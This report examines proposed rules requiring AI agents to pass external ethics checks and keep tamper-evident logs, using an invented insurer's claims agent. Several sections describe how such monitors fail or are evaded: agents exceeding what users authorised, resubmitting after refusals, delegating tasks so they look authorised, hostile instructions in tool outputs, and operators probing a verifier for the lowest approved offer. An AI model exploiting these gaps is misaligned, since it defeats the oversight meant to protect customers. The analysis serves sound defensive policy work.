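# Requiring deployed AI systems to use external ethics checks and tamper-evident logs

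## What the requirement would make an AI system do

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as paying an insurance claim or sending a message, as well as producing text. Agents now take these actions without an employee approving each step. One proposed response is a two-part legal duty on the operator, the organisation that runs the AI system and is responsible for its use. Before taking an action, the system would have to submit it to a service outside the operator's control, which would judge whether it is acceptable. The operator would also have to keep records of the system's conduct in a form that shows whether they have been changed later.

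The request to the outside service is an *external ethics check*. The body that runs the service is the *verifier*, and its answer, the *verdict*, allows the action, refuses it or refers it to a person. The record is a *tamper-evident log*. Someone can still alter it afterwards, but doing so leaves a detectable mismatch. The check can stop a harmful action, while the log by itself can only let people establish later what happened and perhaps make the operator more careful in the meantime. A legislature could impose either duty without the other. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, for example, covers only record-keeping.

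### One payment, from check to log entry

From here on, this report uses the example of an invented insurer, with made-up round numbers. The insurer's claims agent handles 2,500 claims a day and takes 40 actions on each, or 100,000 actions a day. These include opening the policy, reading photographs of the damage, querying a garage's estimate, writing to the customer, and paying or refusing the claim. One in 1,000 actions, or 100 a day, should not go ahead. Some of these involve fraud that the agent has missed, such as a payout to a bank account given in a forged email. Others are wrongs on the insurer's side, such as a letter pressing a widow to settle for half of what the insurer owes her. The remaining 99,900 actions are unobjectionable.

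An AI agent that handles insurance claims might decide to pay a garage 1,840 euros for a dented door. Usually the agent holds the credentials for the payment system, so it can make the payment as soon as it decides to. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes taking those credentials away for designated high-risk actions. The agent instead declares the action it intends and receives a random identifier for it. It then collects signed statements from independent sources, each tied to that identifier and each with an expiry time. For the garage payment, these might confirm that the policy was in force and that the bank account belongs to the garage. A central hub checks the signatures, applies fixed rules to the facts and refuses by default. If the rules permit the action, the hub carries it out or issues a narrow permission for it, and adds the decision to a tamper-evident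 log.

Fixed rules can settle whose bank account it is, but an external ethics check would have to settle whether a lawful but mean offer to the widow is acceptable, which fixed rules cannot do. In the insurer's case, a verifier therefore replaces the rules. A gateway, which is software between the agent and the payment system, holds the 1,840 euros and sends the verifier the amount, the payee, the claim history and the agent's stated grounds. The verifier returns a signed "allow". The gateway compares the verdict with the waiting payment, releases the money, and logs the request, the verdict, the time and the bank's confirmation. If the verifier refuses instead, the gateway keeps holding the money and logs the refusal. If the verifier refers the case, the payment waits for a claims handler. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what agents execute, has the same three outcomes, named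 permit, deny and defer.

The comparison in the middle of that sequence matters because, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, an agent's final action can differ from the plan that somebody approved, and evidence can expire or a policy can change in between. They therefore separate the decision from the authority to act. A favourable decision supports a separate grant, which covers one exact action and can be used only once. In a small test program for money transfers, they made 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant and repeated this 100 times. Exactly one attempt succeeded each time. Without some safeguard of this kind, the insurer could pay the garage twice on a single decision.

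The log entry needs similar care. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a receipt that both the agent and the checking service sign, which makes it harder for either to deny the exchange later. A signed verdict doesn't show whether any money moved, so the insurer's entry also includes the bank's confirmation.

### Consulting, obeying and recording

Consulting a verifier, obeying it and recording what happened are separate obligations, and a statute can impose one without the others. A policy engine sold by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, shows how an agent can consult a verifier without having to obey it. The engine evaluates what an agent tries to do with its tools, and AWS's technical documentation page *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* lists two modes. In "enforce" mode, the engine blocks what the policies forbid. In "log only" mode, it records whether it would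 have allowed each action but lets all of them through. AWS offers the second mode for testing, which is a sensible use. But an insurer that permanently ran its agent in this mode, and ignored 100 correct warnings a day, would still satisfy duties to consult and to record.

Ensuring that the AI system obeys is also harder than a statute might suggest. Wu and colleagues stress that an "allow" from the decision-maker does not make the action depend on the decision. For that, every route to the payment system has to run through the gateway. If an old batch-payment program still accepts instructions from the agent, a payment can go through even after the verifier refuses it. Whether such routes exist depends on how the insurer's computers are set up, which the verifier's decisions can't show.

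Keeping records is useful even if the operator consults nobody. Records also help make the duty to consult enforceable, since an operator without them would struggle to show a regulator that it had consulted anyone.

### How the two duties differ from existing safeguards

The external check would assess an AI system's individual actions, whereas an audit before release assesses the system as a whole. In a report on managing the risks of agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) want outside evaluators to test agents under realistic conditions before deployment. They also want monitoring to continue afterwards, because an agent that carries information from one session to the next may drift away from the version that passed. A check at the moment of action would catch some of that drift, but it would not establish whether the agent's software had been tampered with. *Five Primitives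 for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) follows a customer-support agent's email through identification, authorisation and signed record, and acknowledges that every step would run identically if someone had replaced one of the agent's software components the day before.

China's AI ethics rules could be confused with this requirement because they also involve outside ethics services, but those services review a project or a technology, not individual decisions by a deployed system. The rules require companies, universities and other organisations that create AI systems to set up ethics review committees or outsource the work, according to the introduction to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the draft by a research centre at Georgetown University. Mayer Brown's *Artificial intelligence a brave new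 world* (2025), a law firm's summary of the draft, adds that local or sectoral authorities may establish "ethics service centers" for review, training and advice. The government issued a final trial version in April 2026.

The operator's own safety filter works much more like an external verifier. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announces a filter that sits outside the agent's code, intercepts each request to a tool, and allows or denies it. An external verifier would occupy the same position, but with the AWS product, the customer's own security and compliance teams write the rules. Such a filter may well stop the forged bank account, which costs the insurer money. It protects the widow less, because her low settlement saves the insurer money.

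Human approval replaces the verifier's judgement with a person's. It suits rare, serious decisions, and the "refer" verdict exists to request it. It does not scale to the claims agent, whose 100,000 daily approvals would take about 833 hours at thirty seconds each, the work of about 104 people on eight-hour shifts. Many of those people would soon stop reading what they were approving. Bengio and colleagues report that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both treat approval fatigue as a core weakness of this safeguard.

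Nearly every business system already keeps a log, usually a file that an administrator with the right password can edit without trace. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assume that the keeper of the log is untrustworthy. The keeper must therefore be able to prove to auditors that each entry is still present and that the current log is consistent with the versions they saw earlier. The usual building block is a hash, a short fingerprint of data that changes if any part of the data changes. A tamper-evident log cannot show events it never recorded, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a logging system for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

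### Where the two ideas come from

The check comes from machine ethics, the study of how to build moral constraints into machines. One early design was the "ethical governor", which vets a robot's proposed actions before the robot carries them out. The log comes from older, more practical work. *NovaFabric* (2026), another logging system for agents, traces it to earlier work in security engineering. Haber and Stornetta chained hashes together to time-stamp documents, Schneier and Kelsey protected the entries that a computer had written before an intruder took it over, and Certificate Transparency applied append-only logs at the scale of the internet. The log is also modeled on aviation's flight recorder, which roboticists adapted as the "ethical black box".

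*Responsible-AI-by-Design* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), a catalogue of design patterns, lists a "continuous ethical validator" and an ethical black box as separate features that a designer can adopt individually. The validator monitors the outcomes of a system's decisions and sends an alert when they breach ethical requirements, but it does not block actions. Ternary Moral Logic, a self-published scheme, combines a check that can block actions with a log, under the rule "no log, no action".

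In the best-known academic version of "ethics as a service", an independent board oversees the company that builds an AI system, and no one queries the board before each action. *Ethics as a service* (Morley, Elhalal and colleagues, 2021) takes its model from cloud computing. It argues that handing all ethical judgement to a third party, like renting finished software, is too strict and takes little account of context. A company that does everything itself, as if renting bare servers, can choose whatever principles flatter it. The paper therefore prefers to divide the work. The board would write an ethical code together with the people whom the products affect, approve a list of tools and audit the company's conduct. The company's own staff would work out what each principle means for their product, choose tools from the list and publish their reasons. The board's process would apply when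 the company decides what to build, while it builds it and after release. A footnote dissociates the proposal from the offers of Google and other large technology firms to audit their customers' AI systems.

Both sides of the argument over a mandate can draw on this paper. It criticizes developers for treating ethics tools as a one-off test and holds that ethical evaluation has to become an integral part of a system's operation, as it would with a check before every action. It also warns that fully external review can dull and de-skill a company's employees and relieve them of responsibility. Claims managers, for example, could answer every complaint by saying that the verifier allowed the decision. The paper offers no evidence on how strong either effect is. When it was written, a partial pilot had only just begun, and whether the model works in practice was "yet to be seen".

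### One name for many possible rules

"A mandate" is shorthand for a family of rules, and the members differ enough that someone could reasonably support one and oppose another.

The requirement's effect depends heavily on which actions it covers. In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, only designated actions need authorisation, and the organisation that deploys the system designates them. A law that copied this feature would cover only the actions the operator chose. If the insurer designated only the final payment or refusal on each claim, the verifier would receive 2,500 requests a day instead of 100,000, and would never check the letter to the widow. The scope is narrow because collecting evidence from several outside services takes time and engineering that a routine action may not justify. Even if every action needed authorisation, an agent could still pursue a harmful goal by breaking it into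 steps that each look legitimate, as Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges.

Who keeps the log matters as much as how it is built. An append-only log that the operator runs on its own systems can give evidence of tampering, but *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that outsiders still have to trust the operator. The provider, which develops the AI system or sells it under its own name, also has to build in the means of recording before any operator can use them. Bengio and colleagues assign building the logging to developers, and configuring it and protecting the log to deployers. A duty that named only the insurer might require records that its software cannot produce.

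The remaining choices are whether the verdict is binding, who runs the verifier, who may read the log, and how long the operator keeps it. The table compares two hypothetical mandates, one weak and one strong. A real law could combine provisions from both.

| Choice | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and actions | Systems in legally defined high-risk categories; actions that the operator lists | Every deployed agent; every action it takes through a tool |
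| Force of the verdict | Advisory: the operator may go ahead if it notes why | Binding: no action without an "allow" |
| Verifier | A firm that the operator picks and pays | A public body, or a licensed firm that the regulator assigns |
| Keeper of the log | The operator alone | The operator, which regularly lodges hashes of the log with an outside party |
| Readers | The regulator, on request after an incident | The regulator at any time; customers, for entries about themselves |
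| Retention | Six months | Ten years |

Under the weak version, the insurer submits one question per claim to a firm it can replace, and it can overrule the answer. Under the strong version, it submits 40 questions per claim to a body it did not choose, and any of the 99,900 unobjectionable actions could be mistakenly refused. If a verifier takes two seconds to reply, the weak version adds two seconds to a claim, and the strong version adds 80 seconds if the actions happen one after another.

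## How an outside ethics check reaches a verdict, and how far to trust it

Commercial software already performs most of the steps an external ethics check would need, though it checks for security threats rather than ethical wrongs. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, lets a customer connect an agent to an outside monitoring system. According to Microsoft's developer documentation, the agent sends that system the details of a planned action before using a tool, and the system replies "approve" or "block". An ethics verifier could use the same kind of connection, but it would be harder to determine how far to trust its verdicts.

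### What the agent sends and what comes back

A verifier can learn very little from an instruction to pay a garage 1,840 euros alone. Microsoft says that in Copilot Studio, the request sent to the verifier also includes the results of the agent's earlier steps and information about the user. Visual Studio Magazine's *Copilot Studio adds near real time security controls for AI agents* (2025) also lists the user's prompt and the chat history. The insurer's equivalent would be the damage report, the policy and the correspondence with the customer.

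Sending an ethics check more information does not always improve its verdicts. Anthropic built a check for its coding agent, Claude Code, in which a separate model, called a classifier, examines the agent's riskier actions before they run and allows or blocks each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company withholds the agent's own explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. The company also withholds what the agent's tools return, because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic put both back, the classifier became worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. But without them, if the agent cancels a job by a number that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic's result supports leaving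 the agent's stated reasons for a payment out of what the insurer's gateway sends to the check.

Outside checks differ in the verdicts they can return. According to Pangea's documentation, the connection between its security service and Copilot Studio supports only "allow" or "block" for a whole action. A verifier with only these options could refuse the letter that offers the widow half of what the insurer owes her, but it could not correct the amount or refer the letter to a person. Some research designs offer more options. The check in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) can pass an action, block it, or tell the agent what is wrong so that it can try again. After a set number of failed attempts, the check blocks the action permanently and sends the whole history to a person. In *OSGuard* (2026), an agent that operates a computer receives a short explanation of each refusal and proposes a different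 action from the same screen.

Feedback after a refusal helps the agent get good actions approved, but it also gives bad actions more chances to pass. Suppose a verifier misses 5% of bad letters and the insurer's agent may submit three versions of each. If the verifier's errors on the three versions are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 14%. Anthropic requires the agent to stop and turn to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. The check in *StepGuard* (2026) prompts the agent to reconsider without explaining the refusal.

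A refusal from an outside check has no effect unless other software acts on it. According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio does so itself, and when the outside system returns a refusal, the agent stops working and shows the user a notice that it has blocked the message.

### Why a verdict has to cover one exact action

Suppose the verifier approves the payment to the garage. Before the money leaves, the agent reads a forged email with new bank details and changes the account number. The verdict may have been sound for the original payment, but it doesn't cover the changed one. The risk is greater if the verifier sees only a plan. Visual Studio Magazine described this arrangement in Copilot Studio in 2025, where the agent sent its plan, including the tools and actions it intended to use, before starting work.

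The single-use grant that Wu and colleagues propose closes this gap. Every detail that matters, including the amount and the recipient, must be fixed before the decision. Software then puts these details into a standard format and computes their hash, which the grant includes. Before paying, the gateway computes the hash of the pending payment. If the account number has changed, the hashes won't match and the grant won't work. Wu and colleagues' test program includes a case with a swapped recipient.

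A grant also becomes unusable if the rules, the evidence or the relevant context changes after the verdict, and the gateway must request a new decision. The issuer can revoke a grant before anyone uses it. Wu and colleagues ran 100 tests in which a revocation and an attempt to use the grant arrived together, and each ended in a valid state, with the grant either used or revoked.

These measures secure the link between the verdict and the action, but they don't ensure that the verdict is good. Wu and colleagues don't claim that the evidence is true or that the payment system carries out the action faithfully. They also require the same inputs to produce the same decision, and they forbid the decision step from consulting a model without declaring it. If a verifier used a language model to judge the widow's letter, it would presumably have to submit the model's output as declared evidence,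 which fixed rules would then weigh.

### Judging by written rules

The roboticist Ronald Arkin developed an ethical governor for military robots that judged actions by written rules. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) cite it as an example of the most common symbolic approach, which limits a system's choices with rules drawn from an ethical theory. They also describe a system that ranks principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", then chooses the action that violates them least. That system relies on other software to identify which principles an action would violate, which is often the difficult part.

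De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built and measured a modern rule-based system called SLEEC@run.time, where SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Their scenario is a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre that helps patients with diabetes follow a diet and an exercise programme. It receives health data from each patient's smartwatch, counts exercise repetitions with its camera, brings meals and calls staff.

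Nine rules constrain the robot. Each has a default, and most have exceptions, with later exceptions overriding earlier ones. If a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot explains why they can't eat yet, but if their glucose is low, it brings an approved snack and informs the nurse. If somebody asks for a patient's data, the robot shares it, but if the patient has not consented or the person has no authority to see it, the robot refuses and explains why. During training, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it encourages them instead, or asks them how to proceed if it has already encouraged them. If the exercise has caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts the nurse.

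The team translated these rules into a formal model that a computer can run. One component turns sensor readings into true-or-false conditions. Another works out what the rules require, and a third sends the resulting task to the robot, which gives it priority over its existing plans. In the main tests, this software ran on a separate computer connected to the robot by Wi-Fi. Unlike the verifier in the insurer's example, it prescribed actions as well as objecting to them.

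To validate the rules, two members of the team interviewed four academics, revising the rules between interviews. All four worked in fields related to computer science and had published on SLEEC rules. They generally found the rules correct, proposed a new one about patients who complain of tiredness, and improved the rule on closing the door for privacy when the room is too warm. Their criticism was useful, but they were a convenience sample from a small research community, and nurses and patients might have objected to different things.

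The team then generated 750 test cases with random conditions and worked out in advance what the rules required in each. The system gave the expected answer every time. The robot received its task 76.1 milliseconds after the conditions changed, on average, and never more than 104 milliseconds after. Evaluating the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds of that average. The team also tested artificial rulebooks with up to 60 rules and 1,200 clauses, and evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. Checking nine rules for one robot takes little time, but a verifier that covered every kind of business would need a far larger rulebook.

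The perfect score shows only that the software followed its rules, not that the rules were right, because the expected answers came from the same rules. The tests also specified which conditions held, so the system never had to recognise them itself. This is a serious limitation for the rule that permits different food if the patient is "particularly distressed", but a minor one for "the room is too warm", which the model defines as 26 degrees or more. The team demonstrated only the exercise rule on an actual humanoid robot, and without its time limits.

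An insurer's verifier would have the same strengths and weaknesses. A rule could block any settlement below 90% of the assessor's figure unless the customer has had legal advice. With that rule, the verifier would block the letter to the widow every time, and the insurer could see why. But it would let through a letter offering her the full amount after eight months of pointless delay, unless someone had also written a rule about delay.

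### Judging with a trained classifier

A classifier learns from examples or applies general instructions, so it can assess a letter that no rule anticipated, but its errors are harder to predict. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. A quick first stage errs on the side of blocking and wrongly refused 8.5% of acceptable actions. A slower second stage reconsiders only the refusals. With both stages, the false alarm rate fell to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by the company's employees, but the classifier missed 17% of actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. That miss rate is based on only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

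Harder tests produce much worse figures. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment that used deliberately ambiguous tasks to probe the boundary between authorised and unauthorised actions. The same product missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions and refused 22 of 111 acceptable ones. A language model decided which verdicts were correct, with human verification, so the figures depend on its judgement. Everyday use would contain fewer ambiguous cases, but the disputes for which people might want an ethics check are often ambiguous.

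A classifier trained on one kind of material does not work reliably on another. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3, a classifier built to recognise harmful text, missed 15% of violations in a curated collection and 46% on a benchmark of hostile instructions to agents, with false alarm rates of 9% and 10%. In *Parallax* (2026), a security system at its strictest setting blocked 18 of 50 legitimate software-development actions. Fourteen of those errors came from a classifier trained to spot malicious text, which wrongly flagged ordinary emails and file operations. The default setting sends those kinds of action to a more careful evaluator, and there the system blocked none of the 50. An ethics classifier trained on moral dilemmas could easily have similar trouble with payment instructions.

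Many false alarms occur because harmless actions resemble harmful ones. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) found that one external guardrail often refused agents that were reading error logs or deleting files as part of an authorised task. The insurer would see this with bank details, because a customer who has changed banks and a fraudster who has forged an email both ask for payment to a new account. *StepGuard* analysed 307 false alarms. About a quarter involved a suspicious situation that the agent had handled safely, and another fifth were clumsy work that the classifier flagged as dangerous.

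These error rates mostly concern security, where people can usually agree afterwards which actions were harmful. The nearest equivalent for ethics is the "ethical Turing test", which Allen and colleagues proposed in 2000. Anderson and Anderson later carried out a version of it. Charisi and colleagues explain that a machine and an ethicist resolve the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if its choices are similar enough to the ethicist's. Passing would show that a verifier agreed with one ethicist about one set of hard cases. The same verifier might fail if compared with a different ethicist, and the result would be little help in predicting how often it would refuse an ordinary payment.

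### Referring the decision to people

Human reviewers can ask the people involved what happened, which neither rules nor classifiers can do. But they are poor at spotting one bad request among many harmless ones. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

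Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the classifier. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Even so, Anthropic's usage data are consistent with the study's results. Users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans that the agent asks them to approve. That supports keeping the "refer" verdict for doubtful cases, with the reason for the doubt attached. The number of cases referred would depend on the false alarm rate.

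### Whose standard the verifier would apply

Requiring external ethics checks makes sense only if there is a standard to apply and the verifier has enough information to apply it. The verifier's errors must also be tolerable, and its judgement must be better than the operator's.

Software cannot supply the ethical standard it checks against. The formal model of an ethical robot in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) depends on ethical priorities that somebody outside the system has already decided. Charisi and colleagues warn that choosing a set of principles for a machine settles long-standing philosophical disputes in an ad hoc way. Training a classifier still involves this choice, because whoever selects its features, such as consequences or motives, has largely chosen the moral theory. Charisi and colleagues also warn of "cultural imperialism", since a product made in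 one society may carry that society's ethics into another. An insurer that operates in 12 countries could find that its verifier treats a hard bargain as normal commerce in one country and as abuse in another.

Regulators, designers and users could each set part of the standard that an ethics check applies, but existing standards may not help them much. Charisi and colleagues note that BS 8611, a British standard for robots, identifies the issues that ethical decisions should address but doesn't say how to resolve them. If a government decided how to resolve them, it would have to defend its decisions politically, which is at least a recognised way of settling such disputes.

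The interviews about the care robot suggest that disagreement can matter less than it first appears. The academics gave different reasons for the rule that stops the robot from sharing data without consent. One considered it a legal requirement, while two thought it protected the patient's autonomy. The robot would refuse to share the data in either case. People with quite different moral views may similarly agree that an insurer should not lie to a widow about what her policy covers.

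A common reply to the problem of moral disagreement is to confine the check to the law and to rules that almost everyone accepts. The verifier would refuse forged documents, unlawful discrimination and plain deception, and would leave contested matters to the operator. This reply works as a defence of a narrower requirement, because a regulator can publish such rules and an operator can challenge a verdict by pointing to the rule. But the narrower check would allow the letter that lawfully offers the widow half of what the insurer owes her, provided that the letter is honest. It would mostly be an outside assessment of legal compliance, with a few shared moral rules added. That could still be worth having, but calling it an ethics check would be misleading, because the insurer could present an "allow" as evidence that its offer was fair when the verifier had not checked for fairness.

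### What the verifier cannot see

The verifier bases its verdict only on what the operator sends. If the insurer leaves out the assessor's report, an offer of half may look generous. A rule requiring the report would help, but an insurer that wanted a favourable verdict could still choose an assessor likely to side with it.

A check can reach the wrong verdict even when it has the facts. Anthropic examined its classifier's misses and found that in most of them the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed changes, and the classifier treated this as permission for a destructive command that the user had never mentioned. Similarly, a verifier might treat the widow's "please just get this over with" as acceptance of a low settlement.

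Giving a check well-chosen additional facts can reduce its errors. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic cases, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Other additions reduce one kind of error but increase another. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), adding a camera image cut one robot guardrail's false alarm rate from about 27% to 18%, but the guardrail also missed more attacks because the image diluted the signs of danger. Every additional fact also reduces privacy.

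Harm that builds up over many steps is a more basic difficulty. The insurer's agent might ask the widow for a death certificate, then a certified copy, then a translation, then a newer copy. Each request is defensible, and after the fourth she gives up. *StepGuard* reports that its classifier needs to improve on workflows whose risks emerge only when the steps are combined. A verifier that remembered the whole claim could count the requests. It would still miss a pattern that appears only across claims, such as slightly lower offers for customers over 70, because any single offer might be reasonable. An audit of the insurer's records could compare thousands of offers, so it is better suited to finding such a pattern than a check on each action.

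An operator can also divide work between agents. Anthropic found that when one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent's classifier treats the instruction as a user request, so the task appears fully authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over and again when the results come back. An external verifier would need to do the same, so it would have to know which agents work together.

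### Why most refusals could be wrong

Even an accurate verifier would often be wrong when it refused an action, because so few of the insurer's actions are bad. Of the agent's 100,000 daily actions, 100 should not go ahead. With a 5% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate, the verifier stops 95 of the bad actions and 999 of the 99,900 good ones. About 9% of its 1,094 refusals are therefore right.

If *b* is the share of actions that are bad, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of refusals that are right is *b*(1 − *m*) divided by *b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*. When bad actions are rare, this share depends mostly on the false alarm rate. Even if the verifier missed no bad actions, only about 9% of its refusals would be right. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1%, however, reduces the mistaken refusals to about 100 and makes 49% of refusals right.

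The table also applies some measured error rates to the insurer. These rates come from tests on coding agents and benchmarks, so they illustrate the arithmetic but do not predict how an insurance verifier would perform.

| Error rates | Bad actions stopped | Good actions refused | Refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed: 5% misses, 1% false alarms | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Assumed: 5% misses, 0.1% false alarms | 95 | 100 | 49% |
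| Anthropic's classifier: 17% misses, 0.4% false alarms | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| Llama Guard 3 on the agent benchmark: 46% misses, 10% false alarms | 54 | 9,990 | 0.5% |

The check can still be worthwhile despite the low percentage. At a 1% false alarm rate, the insurer gets between ten and eleven mistaken refusals for each bad action it stops. The check is worth using if a mistaken refusal delays a letter by a few minutes and a bad action costs a customer thousands of euros, but not if each mistaken refusal leaves a family waiting a week for money they need.

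What happens after a refusal therefore matters as much as the error rate. For Anthropic's users, a false alarm usually leads to just one retry, because the agent looks for another way to do the task. In *AgentGuard* (2026), reviewers examined what happened when a guardrail intervened in a coding agent's work. They counted 129 runs in which the guardrail prevented a problem, and in 100 of these the agent still finished all its harmless work. But in 55 runs the agent left some harmless work undone, and in seven the guardrail caused a problem.

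If the insurer refers every refusal to a claims handler who spends five minutes on it, 1,094 refusals a day take about 91 hours, or the work of eleven to twelve people. About nine in ten of those refusals would be mistaken, so handlers may well start to overrule the verifier out of habit. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, two people could do the work, and about half the refusals they reviewed would be justified.

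The errors also accumulate over a claim. If each claim takes 40 actions and errors are independent, a 1% false alarm rate would cause at least one mistaken refusal in about a third of entirely proper claims. A 0.1% rate would do so in about 4%.

The verifier's objections are more often right if it checks only the actions most likely to be bad. Suppose the insurer submits only the 2,500 final payments and refusals, which include 40 of the 100 bad actions. With 5% misses and 1% false alarms, the verifier stops 38 bad actions and about 25 good ones, so it is right about roughly 61% of the actions it stops. It never checks the other 60 bad actions. A legislature would have to choose between a broad check whose objections are usually wrong and a narrow one that misses most bad actions.

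### Whether the verifier would judge better than the operator

The insurer knows more than any verifier about most questions on a claim. It has the whole file, experienced staff and a direct interest in catching fraud. Anthropic's comparison with human testers shows that an automatic check is valuable, whoever runs it. It doesn't show that an outside body would do better, because the classifier that outperformed the testers was the developer's own.

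The verifier's advantage is independence. When the insurer profits from doing wrong, as with the widow's settlement, a judge with no stake in the answer may decide better than one who knows more but benefits from a bad decision. The case for requiring the check is therefore strongest for actions where the operator's interests conflict with those of the people affected, and weak for ordinary fraud and error.

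A system that can work out how to treat people well can also be used to treat them badly. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with two small humanoid robots, one helping the other, which stood in for a person. The stand-in had to choose between two buttons, one rewarded and one penalised, and the helper had information about which was which. The helper predicted the outcomes of five possible actions and chose the one with the best result for the stand-in. If the stand-in headed for the wrong button, the helper waved its arms to point out the right one.

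Vanderelst and Winfield then changed a single line of code. When the robot scored outcomes by its own reward, it went to the winning button itself and ignored the person. When they put a minus sign in front of the person's score, it directed the person to the losing button, using the same ability to predict outcomes that had let it help.

The experiment was very simple, and someone with full access to a program can usually reverse its purpose. A swindler could also build a predictive system without ethics research. Still, the argument applies to a verifier that can recognise which letters would pressure a grieving customer into settling. An insurer with a copy of the verifier's model could use it to write such letters, and one with unlimited trial requests could look for the lowest offer that still receives an "allow". A verifier would therefore have to keep its model private and limit repeated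 requests.

Vanderelst and Winfield consider making robots confirm their ethical rules with a secure server, which would disable any robot that failed the check. They think this is feasible but unlikely to deter determined designers or hackers, and conclude that preventing misuse requires regulation. An external ethics check would assess the action itself, so an insurer that secretly altered its agent would still face the same verdict on the widow's letter. But the verifier would then contain the line of code that decides what counts as a good outcome, and whoever controlled the verifier could change that line for every operator at once.

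## Delay, and what happens when the check does not answer

An external ethics check delays every action that needs a verdict first, including the 99,900 a day that the insurer's agent gets right. If each check takes 0.3 seconds and the agent performs its 40 actions one after another, the checks add 12 seconds to a claim. A customer who expects to wait days for a decision would not notice, but a delay of even 0.3 seconds would be far too long for a car that needs to brake. Both systems also need a rule for what to do when no verdict arrives.

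### Where the time goes

The request has to travel to the verifier and back, it may wait in a queue, and the verifier has to evaluate it. If the verdict is "refer", a person also has to read the case.

The network and the evaluation can be the smallest parts of the delay. In the care robot tests by De Sanctis and colleagues, the delay averaged 76 milliseconds. Applying the rules took less than 2 milliseconds of that, and a round trip over the local Wi-Fi took 3.4. Most of the rest came from the surrounding software, which tracked changing conditions, called the rule engine and passed messages between programs.

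An outside verifier would be further away than a computer on the same Wi-Fi. Web browsers have long made a comparable query over the public internet to check whether a website's security certificate is still valid. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025), a post by the maker of Firefox, puts the median delay from these queries at 100 milliseconds. The queries used to be slower, with ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a blog post by a Chrome engineer, giving a median of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second. A mean so far above the median implies that some queries took much longer than a second.

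Evaluation takes longer as the standard becomes more complicated. The care robot's rule engine handled artificial rulebooks of about 300 clauses in less than 0.3 seconds. A language model usually takes longer than a small rulebook because it has to read the case and generate an answer. A two-stage design like Anthropic's shortens the average check. Suppose the first stage takes 0.3 seconds and the second takes another 3. If 8.5% of actions go on to the second stage, which is the rate for acceptable actions with Anthropic's classifier, the average check takes about 0.56 seconds, but about one in twelve takes 3.3 seconds.

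Queues lengthen sharply when a verifier is close to capacity. In the simplest model, with one server and random arrivals, the average time from arrival to verdict is *s*/(1 − *u*), where *s* is the average evaluation time and *u* is the share of the time that the server is busy. If evaluation takes 0.1 seconds on average, the average time to a verdict is 0.2 seconds when the server is busy half the time and 1 second when it is busy 90% of the time. A verifier used by insurers would therefore need spare capacity for surges, such as the morning after a storm, when many insurers receive claims at once.

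Referral to a person takes far longer than any of this. If 1% of the insurer's checks go to a claims handler and each takes an hour to come back, referrals add 36 seconds to the average action, 120 times as much as a 0.3-second check. Most actions involve no referral, but about a third of claims include at least one, and those customers wait an hour or more. Halving unnecessary referrals would save them more time than any improvement in the verifier's speed.

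### Which systems can wait

A claims agent can wait because a short pause changes nothing. The garage simply receives its 1,840 euros 12 seconds later.

A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers more than 8 metres in 0.3 seconds, and about 2 metres in the care robot's 76 milliseconds. Continuing at the same speed while it waits is also a decision, and may be the wrong one. The car also drives through tunnels and areas without mobile coverage. An outside verifier could still check slower decisions, such as whether to accept a journey. But the software that decides when to brake has to run on board. An outside body can test that software before release and investigate it after a crash, but can't approve each braking decision.

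Many systems make some decisions that can wait for an ethics check and others that cannot. A care robot could wait for a verdict before sharing a patient's data, but not before moving out of the way of a falling patient. A law that required checks for whole systems would treat both actions alike, so it would have to specify which types of action need a check or exempt those that cannot wait.

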